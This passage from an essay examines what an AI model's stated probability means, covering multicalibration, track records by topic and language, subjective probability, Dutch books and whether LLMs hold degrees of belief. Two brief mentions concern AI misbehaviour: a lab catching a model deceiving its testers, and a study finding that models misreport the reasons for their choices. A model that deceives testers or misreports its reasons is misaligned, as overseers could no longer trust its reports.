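One fix is to require calibration within many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how a lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn away members who were very likely to repay. The paper proposes *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every group in a large family of groups that may overlap. In each group, among the events given a probability v, the share that happen must be within a small margin of v. The forecaster who says 50% for all 100 candidates fails this test if "ahead in the polls" is one of the groups.

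Somebody must be able to identify the groups beforehand. Ten of the candidates with an 80% forecast lost, and the forecasts look terrible for those ten, but nobody could have picked them out before the vote. The groups must also be large. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a method for learning multicalibrated forecasts from past cases, but explain that a guarantee for every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions. So multicalibration can keep forecasts calibrated for candidates who lead in the polls and have little money, if there are enough of them, but it guarantees nothing about one candidate.

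Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, begin with the problem that modern systems often know so much about each case that no two cases are alike, which leaves nothing to count. They propose a different test. Take a set of real cases and make a copy in which a computer draws each outcome at random, using the forecaster's probabilities. An event with a 70% forecast then happens in the copy with a 70% chance. An inspector sees a case from one set or the other and answers "real" or "copy". The forecaster passes if, for every inspector in an agreed class,

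| P("real", given a real case) − P("real", given a copied case) | ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

"Outcome Indistinguishability" sets out four levels of access for an inspector, who may see only the case and its outcome, see the forecast as well, put new cases to the forecasting program, or read its code. Passing inspection at the second level is essentially multicalibration. At the top two levels, under plausible assumptions, the forecasting program may have to be far more complex than the inspectors. The paper presents this as scientific support for letting auditors query the risk tools that courts use, instead of only reading old predictions. The same argument applies to AI assistants. An auditor who can query one can change a single detail of an election question and check whether the answer changes sensibly.

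Passing such a test gives the number a meaning, but only relative to what can feasibly be computed. Suppose half of a set of events are bound to happen, the other half are bound not to, and no feasible computation can tell which are which. Then 50% for each event is the best anyone can do, and no inspector will find fault with it.

### Using a disagreement as a test

Two forecasters can pass the same group tests and still disagree about many events. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that the disagreement itself supplies the next test. Suppose one forecaster goes by polls and another by fundraising, and we have their forecasts for 1,000 candidates:

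| Polls forecaster | Fundraising forecaster | Candidates | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 350 |
| 80% | 20% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 80% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 20% | 400 | 50 |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 400 of the 500 candidates it put at 80% won, and so did 100 of the 500 it put at 20%. But for the group in the second row, one forecaster's probabilities imply 80 winners and the other's imply 20, and there were 50. Both forecasters are wrong about that group, and nobody would have thought to examine it without comparing their forecasts.

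Suppose two forecasters differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. Those cases split into a set where the first forecaster is higher and a set where the second is higher. At least one of these sets contains at least α/2 of all cases. In that set, the two average forecasts differ by more than ε, so the actual frequency must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. If the set is large enough to measure the frequency accurately, the data will show that at least one forecaster is wrong.

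The forecaster who is wrong then shifts the figures in that set to match the frequency, here by giving all 100 candidates 50%. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, so after a limited number of corrections the two forecasters agree almost everywhere.

The models may agree on something false. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the wet days at random before time began. Records of rain can't distinguish the two, although in the second world every day's true probability is 0% or 100%. Some cases will also remain in dispute, such as that of Kasey, an imagined man among the last 1% of people on whom the models differ. Roth and colleagues suggest giving such people more expert attention or the benefit of the doubt, which is practical because there are few of them.

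For elections, the main obstacle is data. The method needs many settled cases on which the forecasters disagreed, and it assumes that future cases come from the same population as the past ones. Only about a third of the US Senate's 100 seats are up for election every two years, so collecting 100 disagreements about Senate races could take decades, and voters would change in the meantime.

### Which answers make up one record?

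All of these tests assume that someone has decided which forecasts belong to the same forecaster. That is easy for a person, but "ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and its developer can change the model, the instructions and the search tools while keeping the name. Alur and colleagues' pipeline, for example, forecast much better with search than without it, so it has two track records, and averaging them would be misleading.

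An assistant's accuracy can also vary by subject. Suppose its 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time in elections and 80% of the time in sports, and it makes equally many of each. Overall, they come true 70% of the time, but the voter should care about the 60%. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone who has to interpret a calibrated score faces the reference class problem again in this way.

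The best record for the voter would therefore cover election questions answered by the same model version with the same instructions and tools, but that record would be short. Even if the outcomes are independent, measuring the true rate to within 10 percentage points (with 95% confidence) takes about 80 70% forecasts with known outcomes, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 320.

### Differences between topics

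Researchers have begun to measure how much track records differ, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. Several report the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no background. On the roughly 1,500 questions that settled on or after June 30, 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. These are the results for two versions of Claude Opus on five topics:

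| Topic | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |

Geopolitics was the best topic for the older version and the worst for the newer one. With 34 questions, a few bad misses could account for much of that reversal, but it is still a reason not to assume that one version's record applies to the next. Differences between topics are harder to interpret, because a low Brier score may reflect good calibration, good discrimination or easy questions, for example ones that nearly all resolve as "no".

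The paper treats questions that settled after June 2025 as new to all four Claude models, but it lists training data up to August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and up to January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so some of the answers could have been in that data. Opus 4.1, with data up to March 2025, had the fairest test of the four and the best overall score.

Smaller studies give even less certain results by topic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.172 on 24 election questions and 0.326 on 4 economics questions.

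Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 25 questions on each of six topics. They grouped forecasts by confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between a group's mean confidence and its share of correct answers. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.09 in geopolitics to 0.26 in sports. Adding news articles reduced its error from 0.20 to 0.14 in finance but raised it from 0.23 to 0.30 in technology. One question asked whether applications to "MATS" would open in March. Without news articles, a model correctly took MATS for an academic program and said yes, but when given them it took MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and said no.

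I wouldn't put much weight on the figures. With 25 forecasts in five equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of about 0.15 by chance. The models also had to give a yes-or-no answer and a "confidence", and the study scored the confidence as the probability of "yes". GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of "yes" that agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34, so some of the numbers were probably its confidence in a "no".

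The calibration of human forecasts also varies by topic. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that the calibration of prices on Kalshi and Polymarket depends on the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Political prices on both markets tend to be too close to 50%. Political events priced at 70 cents have probably happened somewhat more than 70% of the time, so an assistant that reports such a price as a 70% chance is probably giving too low a number.

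### Differences between wordings and languages

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested wording with 60 invented scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. They asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Their score, in percentage points, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

When answers of exactly 50% are excluded, fourteen models had positive averages, from +4.2 to +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −7.7. When a scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

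A positive skew doesn't show optimism, although the paper calls it that. The skew formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. GPT-5.4's score of +10.0 means that its two answers added up to 110% on average, and the excess could be in either one. A model that gave every scenario an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would be very optimistic but would score zero.

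The result still matters for calibration, because the rates of success and failure in any set of real events add up to 100%. If a model's average answers to the two wordings add up to 110%, at least one of those averages must be too high. The model's answer may therefore need a different correction when one voter asks for the chance that the candidate wins than when another asks for the chance that she loses. The test can't show which wording gives the better answer, because its scenarios are invented and have no outcomes.

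Skew depended less on language than on the choice of model. Across 17 models and six languages, Cho and Koshiyama found that skew had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models, compared with 1.5 points between languages for the same model. There were exceptions, such as Mistral Small, whose skew was +9.6 points in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

Two other studies from late 2026 found that models' calibration varies with language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* found that models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* tested ten small models and changed only the language in which they judged whether an answer was right. This change shifted calibration error by up to 0.04 while accuracy stayed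 the same. These results make it risky to assume that a model's record on English questions holds in Hindi or Arabic. But both studies used questions with known answers, so a Hindi-speaking voter can't use them to work out how far to adjust a 70% forecast.

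## Can the number be a degree of belief?

On the subjective reading, "70%" is how strongly the speaker believes that the candidate will win. This reading can therefore apply to one speaker's statement about one event, whereas frequencies and track records require many events. Making it exact requires a way to measure belief.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently worked out much the same answer in the 1920s. Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, after his death. He rejected measuring a belief by how strong it feels, because people feel very little about the things they are surest of. Donald Gillies gives an example in *The subjective theory*. When he cuts a slice of bread, he firmly believes that it will nourish him and not poison him, but he feels nothing in particular about it. Ramsey instead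 measured a belief by how far a person would act on it, specifically by betting.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the candidate wins. An agent's probability that she wins is the price at which it would be willing to either buy or sell the ticket, so 70% means 70 cents. The agent has to name the price before it learns whether it will be buying or selling. Otherwise, it would name too low a price if it expected to buy and too high a price if it expected to sell.

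This works for single events, since one election is enough to settle the ticket. De Finetti had his students name such prices for Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

Money is an imperfect measure, though. If the stake is someone's life savings, the price partly reflects caution, and if it is a penny, the person may not bother to think. Ramsey therefore replaced money with utility, a measure of how much the agent wants each result. The statistician Leonard Savage went further in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and derived both beliefs and utilities from choices. For example, suppose an agent can choose between a bet that pays $100 if the candidate wins and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the agent prefers the election bet when 60 balls are red and the urn bet when 80 are,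 and has no preference when 70 are, its probability that the candidate will win is 70%.

Savage proved that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if it had exactly one set of probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat all uncertainty as ordinary probability, whether it concerns a fair coin or Donald Trump's re-election. The axioms are demanding, because they require the agent to rank any two gambles, however strange. De Finetti admitted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he thought the fiction useful because calculations need exact inputs.

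### Why the prices should add up

Suppose an assistant gives 60% to "she wins" and 50% to "she does not", and trades at those prices. It pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she wins and 50 cents for one worth $1 if she doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so it spends $1.10 to get $1 back and loses 10 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*. If the assistant's prices were 60 and 30 cents, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for 90 cents and collect $1 from the assistant.

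In general, suppose exactly one of n events will happen, and the agent's prices for them are q₁ to qₙ. If the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket worth S on each event, the bookmaker gains

S × (q₁ + ... + qₙ − 1),

whichever event happens. When the prices add up to more than 1, the bookmaker sells the tickets, and when they add up to less, the bookmaker buys them.

If the prices q₁, ..., qₙ add up to 1, the bookmaker can't choose stakes that guarantee a profit. Let Gᵢ be the bookmaker's gain if event i happens. Then q₁G₁ + ... + qₙGₙ = 0 for any stakes, so the gains can't all be positive.

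The rule for conditional probabilities also follows, with the help of a bet that both sides call off if a condition fails. The hospital manager's assistant gave a 10% chance of a cyberattack and a 20% chance of an outage given an attack, so the chance of both should be 2%. Suppose it says 5% instead. A bookmaker can then make three trades with it:

| Bookmaker's trade | Attack and outage | Attack, no outage | No attack |
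| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells a $1 ticket on both for 5¢ | −95¢ | +5¢ | +5¢ |
| Buys a $1 ticket on an outage for 20¢, called off if there is no attack | +80¢ | −20¢ | 0¢ |
| Buys a 20¢ ticket on an attack for 2¢ | +18¢ | +18¢ | −2¢ |
| Total | +3¢ | +3¢ | +3¢ |

The full result, the Ramsey–de Finetti theorem, is that an agent's prices are safe from a Dutch book if and only if they obey the laws of probability. The assistant that says 60% and 50% is plausible. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, the probabilities GPT-5.4 gave for success and failure also added up to 110% on average.

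The obvious objection is that the assistant isn't betting, and that even a gambler could decline the second ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and that philosophers still dispute what he meant to show and whether any version of the argument works. The best reply is that the two tickets together are worth exactly $1, so an agent that values them at $1.10 has contradicted itself even if nobody takes its money. But this reply assumes that an agent that finds each ticket's price fair must also find the combined price fair for both, and someone who doubts that probabilities have to add up can doubt that too.

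### An argument without bets

De Finetti eventually gave up on betting, which he came to think belonged to the theory of games, and turned to rules that score a forecast by its distance from the outcome. The philosopher James Joyce used the same idea to argue for coherence in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). His argument assumes only that an agent wants its degrees of belief to be close to the truth, which counts as 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

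We can measure an assistant's distance from the truth by adding the squared gaps between its probabilities and the outcomes. If the candidate wins, the assistant that gives 60% to her winning and 50% to her losing has an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41. If she loses, its error is 0.61. An assistant that says 55% and 45% has errors of 0.405 and 0.605, so it is closer to the truth whoever wins. Joyce proved that, for a family of distance measures, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens. With squared gaps, a coherent set never has such an alternative. For example, moving from 70% and 30% to 75% and 25% reduces the error if she wins but increases it if she loses.

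So an incoherent agent needlessly gives up accuracy, even if it never bets. The main objection is that this depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, the assistant with 55% and 45% loses its advantage, because it has the same errors, 0.9 and 1.1, as the assistant with 60% and 50%.

If error is the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), someone who is 70% sure minimizes their expected error by saying 100%, whereas with squared gaps they minimize it by saying 70%. This is a good reason to avoid plain gaps, but it assumes that a coherent 70% is a state of mind worth protecting, which a critic of coherence may not accept.

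### When 70% and 7% are both faultless

Even if both arguments succeed, they establish very little about the election. Two assistants can both be coherent when one gives the candidate a 70% chance and the other gives her 7%. No bookmaker can sell either assistant a set of bets that is sure to lose money, and no alternative set of probabilities is sure to be more accurate than either assistant's. This is true even if both have read the same polls and she leads in all of them.

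Gillies treats this freedom as part of the theory. Reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of belief, so we should speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's, never of *the* probability. Others find this alarming. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, which defends de Finetti, quotes Dawid and Galavotti's remark that his slogan "probability does not exist" made subjectivism seem arbitrary. Dawid and Galavotti name physicists and forensic scientists among those who suspect that subjectivism permits any probability at all. Forensic scientists have good reason to worry, since a court wants to know more than what a witness believes.

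Subjectivists have three replies, all of which work better for elections and hospitals than for an unprecedented event such as human extinction caused by AI this century.

Shared evidence brings opinions together. Suppose the assistants at 70% and 7% see a series of independent polls, and both agree that each result is twice as likely if she is going to win as if she is going to lose. Each poll then doubles the odds they give her. After five polls they are at 99% and 71%, and after ten they are at 99.96% and 98.7%, so their starting points make little difference.

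People's probabilities converge only when they have plenty of evidence and agree about what it means. Real polls share errors, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. With extinction, people disagree even about what the evidence means. When a laboratory catches a model deceiving its testers, one person may see a warning and another may see evidence that testing works, so the same news can push their probabilities further apart. The two groups in the 2022 tournament remained far apart even after months of argument.

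De Finetti's own reply was *exchangeability*. A person treats a series of cases as exchangeable if the probability they give any pattern of results depends only on how many cases turn out each way, not on their order. De Finetti proved that someone who treats an endless series this way will reason as if the series had a fixed but unknown rate, and will learn that rate from experience. This explains why people with different opinions end up agreeing about dice, without supposing that dice have objective probabilities.

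Suppose two analysts regard the regulator's hospital-years as exchangeable. One initially puts the chance of an outage at 70% and the other at 7%, and each gives that initial estimate about as much weight as ten observed cases. After 30 outages in 1,000 hospital-years, the first analyst's estimate is (7 + 30) / (10 + 1,000), or 3.7%, and the second's is 3.0%.

With no earlier cases to count, they would stay at 70% and 7%. They could treat other cases, such as earlier inventions, as exchangeable with extinction by AI, but that choice is also a matter of opinion. Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), points out that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so we can't just count technologies and treat AI as typical. In de Finetti's terms, he denies that the cases are exchangeable.

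The third reply isn't open to de Finetti, because it needs objective chances. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980 that people should match their beliefs to the chances they know about, a rule he called the *Principal Principle*:

P(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

where E is any other evidence that bears on A only through its chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should believe in heads to degree 0.5, unless they have, say, already seen how it landed. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives this rule a betting argument of its own. The idea is easy to see with the coin. An agent who pays 70 cents for a $1 ticket on heads should expect to lose 20 cents, although on a single toss it may win.

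If we knew that the candidate's chance was 40%, the rule would exclude both 70% and 7%. Usually nobody knows the chance, and then the rule only tells an agent to average the possible chances, weighted by how strongly it believes in each. An assistant that gives equal weight to a 90% chance and a 50% chance should say 70%, but those weights still come from its own beliefs. For extinction, no experiment or theory establishes the chances, so someone who began at 7% can choose weights that average 7%.

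### Should anyone put numbers on such events?

Alexander's essay defends giving numerical probabilities even for events that are hard to model, such as people landing on Mars before 2050. He argues partly that numbers are clearer than words, as the product manager at Metaculus also argued. "Very unlikely" describes both reaching Pluto and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, although reaching Andromeda is less likely.

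His more interesting argument is about Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. Suppose the team puts the chance that Joe Biden will be impeached at 17%. The team is well calibrated, and other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure. The number changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who guessed. Alexander thinks it is natural to call a number with these properties a probability. Anyone who objects on metaphysical grounds, he says, can call it "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

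This is convincing, but the 17% is special mostly because of the team's record. A stranger could coherently have a 0.17 degree of belief in impeachment, but the oil trader would have no reason to listen to them. No comparable record supports Alexander's own 20% estimate that AI will destroy humanity before 2100. He grants that people hold such figures more lightly, but argues that a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

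Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani reply to the essay in their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They are critical rationalists, followers of Popper who think that knowledge grows when people guess and then criticize their guesses. They want forecasters to make their assumptions explicit, and they don't defend the frequency reading. They argue that Alexander's use of probability is what cripples communication, partly because it allows 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". They also quote the forecaster Michael Story, who says that officials facing a new disease need an explanation of how it spreads and what they can do about it, as well as a percentage.

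Masrani had made the case at greater length in 2020, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. He criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from the expert community's view that there is roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert, and that the chance is 0.00001%. A third expert then shouts that it is over a thousand times greater than one half. Masrani argues that people can make up and defend any number this way, and that nobody learns anything from the exchange. He accepts probabilities that real or simulated data constrain, and says the rest measure the speaker's confidence.

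Requiring coherence would exclude only the third expert, whose figure is above 100%. It doesn't help to choose between Ord's 50% and Masrani's 0.00001%, which is the same problem as with 70% and 7%, and Masrani is right that exchanging bare numbers won't solve it. His demand for data is harder to apply to Samotsvety, whose forecasts often rest on judgment and still prove accurate. He accepts that some superforecasters are accurate but denies that their success makes anyone else's numbers informative. He seems right about that, and it counts against most figures for extinction, including low ones.

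The two sides also disagree about whether people can avoid using probabilities. In an earlier essay, Alexander imagined a president who learns that an alien craft is approaching. The president would alert the military but not the banana plantations, which suggests the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani answers that the president thinks up options, criticizes them and keeps whichever survives. This describes well how people decide, and it allows for inventing a better option. But a criticism such as "a missile might provoke them" matters only if provocation is likely enough to worry about, so the president seems to need at least a rough comparison of likelihoods, though not a percentage.

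### What a listener learns

If the assistant's 70% only reports its degree of belief, and if an AI system has beliefs at all, the voter learns something about the assistant, roughly what it would pay for the ticket. Alexander compares a scientist's probability to the statement that climatologists believe in global warming. That statement isn't an argument, but the listener learns from it that knowledgeable people have found some arguments convincing. The comparison works only if the speaker is knowledgeable.

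How much the voter learns about the race depends on how often the speaker gives the same answer about winners and about losers. The forecaster who followed the polls in 100 races said "80%" about 40 of the 50 winners and 10 of the 50 losers. Since that answer was four times as common for winners, a voter who thought a similar race was even should move to 80% on hearing it. If another forecaster said "80%" about 25 winners and 25 losers, the voter should stay at 50%, even if those forecasts were just as sincere and coherent. De Finetti's students had good reason to copy the porter's prices because he nearly always did better than they did, whereas from a newcomer's prices they would have learned only what the newcomer thought.

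## Does an AI system have degrees of belief to report?

De Finetti's porter clearly had an opinion about the football match when he named a price for a bet on it. It is less clear that an AI assistant has an opinion when it gives a 70% probability for an election result, because a language model can also write "I had eggs for breakfast" without having eaten any. If the model has no belief about the election, then on the subjective reading its 70% doesn't describe anything.

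Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they report that a model is 75% confident of something, whether models have such states, and whether the usual methods would detect them. They argue that researchers generally mean these reports literally. Developers say they want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own.

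Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether AI systems have degrees of belief. Degrees of belief might best explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated environment with typed commands like "move left" and then describing its layout. But a model might also do this by using statistical patterns in language. A model's statements that it is confident are weak evidence, since it learned to write from people who make such statements.

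### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask it for a percentage. The model picks each piece of text at random, with some choices more likely than others, so the same question might get 70% now and 60% a minute later. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a degree of belief. It could still be good evidence of one, just as a bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram gives good evidence of someone's weight. But somebody would have to find out how much the reports vary and what value they vary around.

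Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and look at the spread of its answers. The spread depends on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly random sampling favors the most likely text. If an answer consists of a single piece of text and has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers 70% on half of its tries, 60% on three tries in ten and 80% on two in ten. At a temperature of 0.5 it answers 70% about two thirds of the time, and as the temperature approaches 0 it always answers 70%. Lowering the temperature makes the model look surer without changing anything it learned. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice, but they know of no explanation of why the spread should reveal a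 belief.

With yes-or-no questions, researchers sometimes estimate a model's confidence by counting how often it says "yes". This works badly for forecasts. Someone who is 70% sure that a candidate will win, and can only answer yes or no, should say "yes" every time, so the count would put their confidence at 100%.

A third method is to read off the probability the model gives to "Yes" as the next word. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so their probabilities should count too. But "probably" and "unlikely" also express an opinion, and it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of writing "Yes" with a 12% probability of writing "probably". The figures also change when researchers reword the question.

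### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also doubt that behavior alone reveals what a model believes. Researchers can encourage people to give honest percentages by paying them according to their Brier scores, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers with access to a model can inspect and alter every number inside it, and they have no such access to a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a pattern of internal activity that marks statements as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that helps determine what the model writes. One way to search for such a pattern is to use a *probe*, a separate program that uses only the model's internal activity to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true.

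They propose four conditions, all of them matters of degree. The better a pattern meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief:

- *Accuracy*: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the readings roughly obey the laws of logic or probability, and two sentences with the same meaning get the same reading.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the pattern works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
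- *Use*: the pattern guides what the model does.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. The two philosophers re-examined an earlier probe that was right more than 80% of the time on simple facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", because it had found something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, since a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass the same checks.

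Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. In large models, they found strong accuracy and evidence of use, since altering the internal activity along the direction their probes had found reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

This is good evidence that large models have something like beliefs about settled facts, but weaker evidence that a model can have a 0.7 degree of belief that a candidate will win. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude future events from tests of accuracy because nobody knows the right answers yet. To read a model's opinion of an election, a researcher has to find the pattern using facts like capital cities and then trust that it works the same way for elections. Degrees of belief also require more coherence than yes-or-no beliefs, and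 coherence was the condition the models met least well.

### Belief as whatever predicts behavior

According to *interpretationism*, a view that the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behavior well. Nobody needs to find a belief inside the system. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains that the supposition has to be much simpler than the alternatives and predict accurately across a wide range of circumstances. People meet this standard and apples don't. Dennett thought that any system that meets it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

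*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the possibility that language models may fail the test because their behavior is too disorganized. The test could also be made too easy. If an assistant gives the candidate a 70% chance and then declines an even-money bet on her, an interpreter could say that it believes the 70% but dislikes winning. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues in a blog post, *do llms have beliefs*, that any behavior fits some bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so the interpreter has to specify beforehand how a rational agent's beliefs should relate to its actions.

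*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports an experiment on nine models. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, it read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read the description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

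For every case they asked for 16 outputs in separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, and two were choices among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these came with no further instructions, and the rest stated the same problem in three ways:

| Instruction | Versions used |
| --- | --- |
| Act if the probability is at least this high | 33.3%, 20%, 10%, 5% |
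| Accept a bet that loses 1 point if the event hasn't happened and wins this many if it has | 2, 4, 9, 19 |
| Treat a missed case as this many times worse than a false alarm | 2, 4, 9, 19 |

The versions match, so an agent that maximizes expected points should accept a bet that either wins 2 points or loses 1 whenever the probability of winning is above 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all 16 outputs there was one number z, the model's degree of belief in that case. They assumed that the numerical answers scatter around z, and that for each decision

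log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z, with b above zero,

so that a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. The values of a and b can differ between decisions but not between cases. After fitting these values on some of the cases, they took new ones, inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The method also predicted decisions when the domain or the style of instruction was not in the data used to fit it.

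For the best models, the numerical probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. If that holds for elections, the assistant's 70% is a very good summary of how it would answer a dozen further questions about bets and decisions.

Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities were a poorer summary. Their decisions also depended on the framing, and they often needed a stronger inferred belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to acting at the thresholds it was given. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief, but not necessarily on the scale of probabilities. If so, we could infer from a weak model's "70%" that it considers a win more likely than an event it puts at 50%, but not what odds it would accept.

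Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. A short program that calculated each patient's risk from a formula and then applied the instructions would pass their test perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that the program has a very limited belief, and that a language model has a richer one because it does the same with werewolves and survey experiments. The test also leaves out future events, since the patients already either had kidney disease or didn't, and the experiments were over.

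A model whose choices are predictable may still misreport the reasons for them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had small language models choose between invented drugs, policies or software tools, each with four graded features, and name the feature that mattered most. A simple statistical model predicted 80% of the choices, but the feature the language model named was the one that best explained its choices only 61% of the time. So when an assistant says "70%, mainly because she is the incumbent", the 70% might be a better guide to its behavior than the explanation.

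### How a model arrives at a confidence figure

Researchers at Google DeepMind have examined where stated confidence comes from. Their experiments concern answer confidence on trivia and exam questions.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model computes its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. They replaced the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after its answer, before, they argue, the model has any information that a rating will be requested. When the replacement came from a different question that the model had answered with low confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the text of the original question and answer was unchanged. The opposite swap raised it, and swaps between questions answered with equal confidence had no comparable effect.

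The activity at the line break also took effect at an earlier stage of processing than the activity at the point where the model writes its rating. The natural explanation is that the model assesses its answer while producing it, stores the assessment and retrieves it later. The assessment seems to reflect more than the probabilities of the words in the answer, because it accounted for variation in stated confidence that those probabilities did not explain. The main experiments did not let the model reason in writing before answering, so the process may differ in an assistant that thinks for several minutes first.

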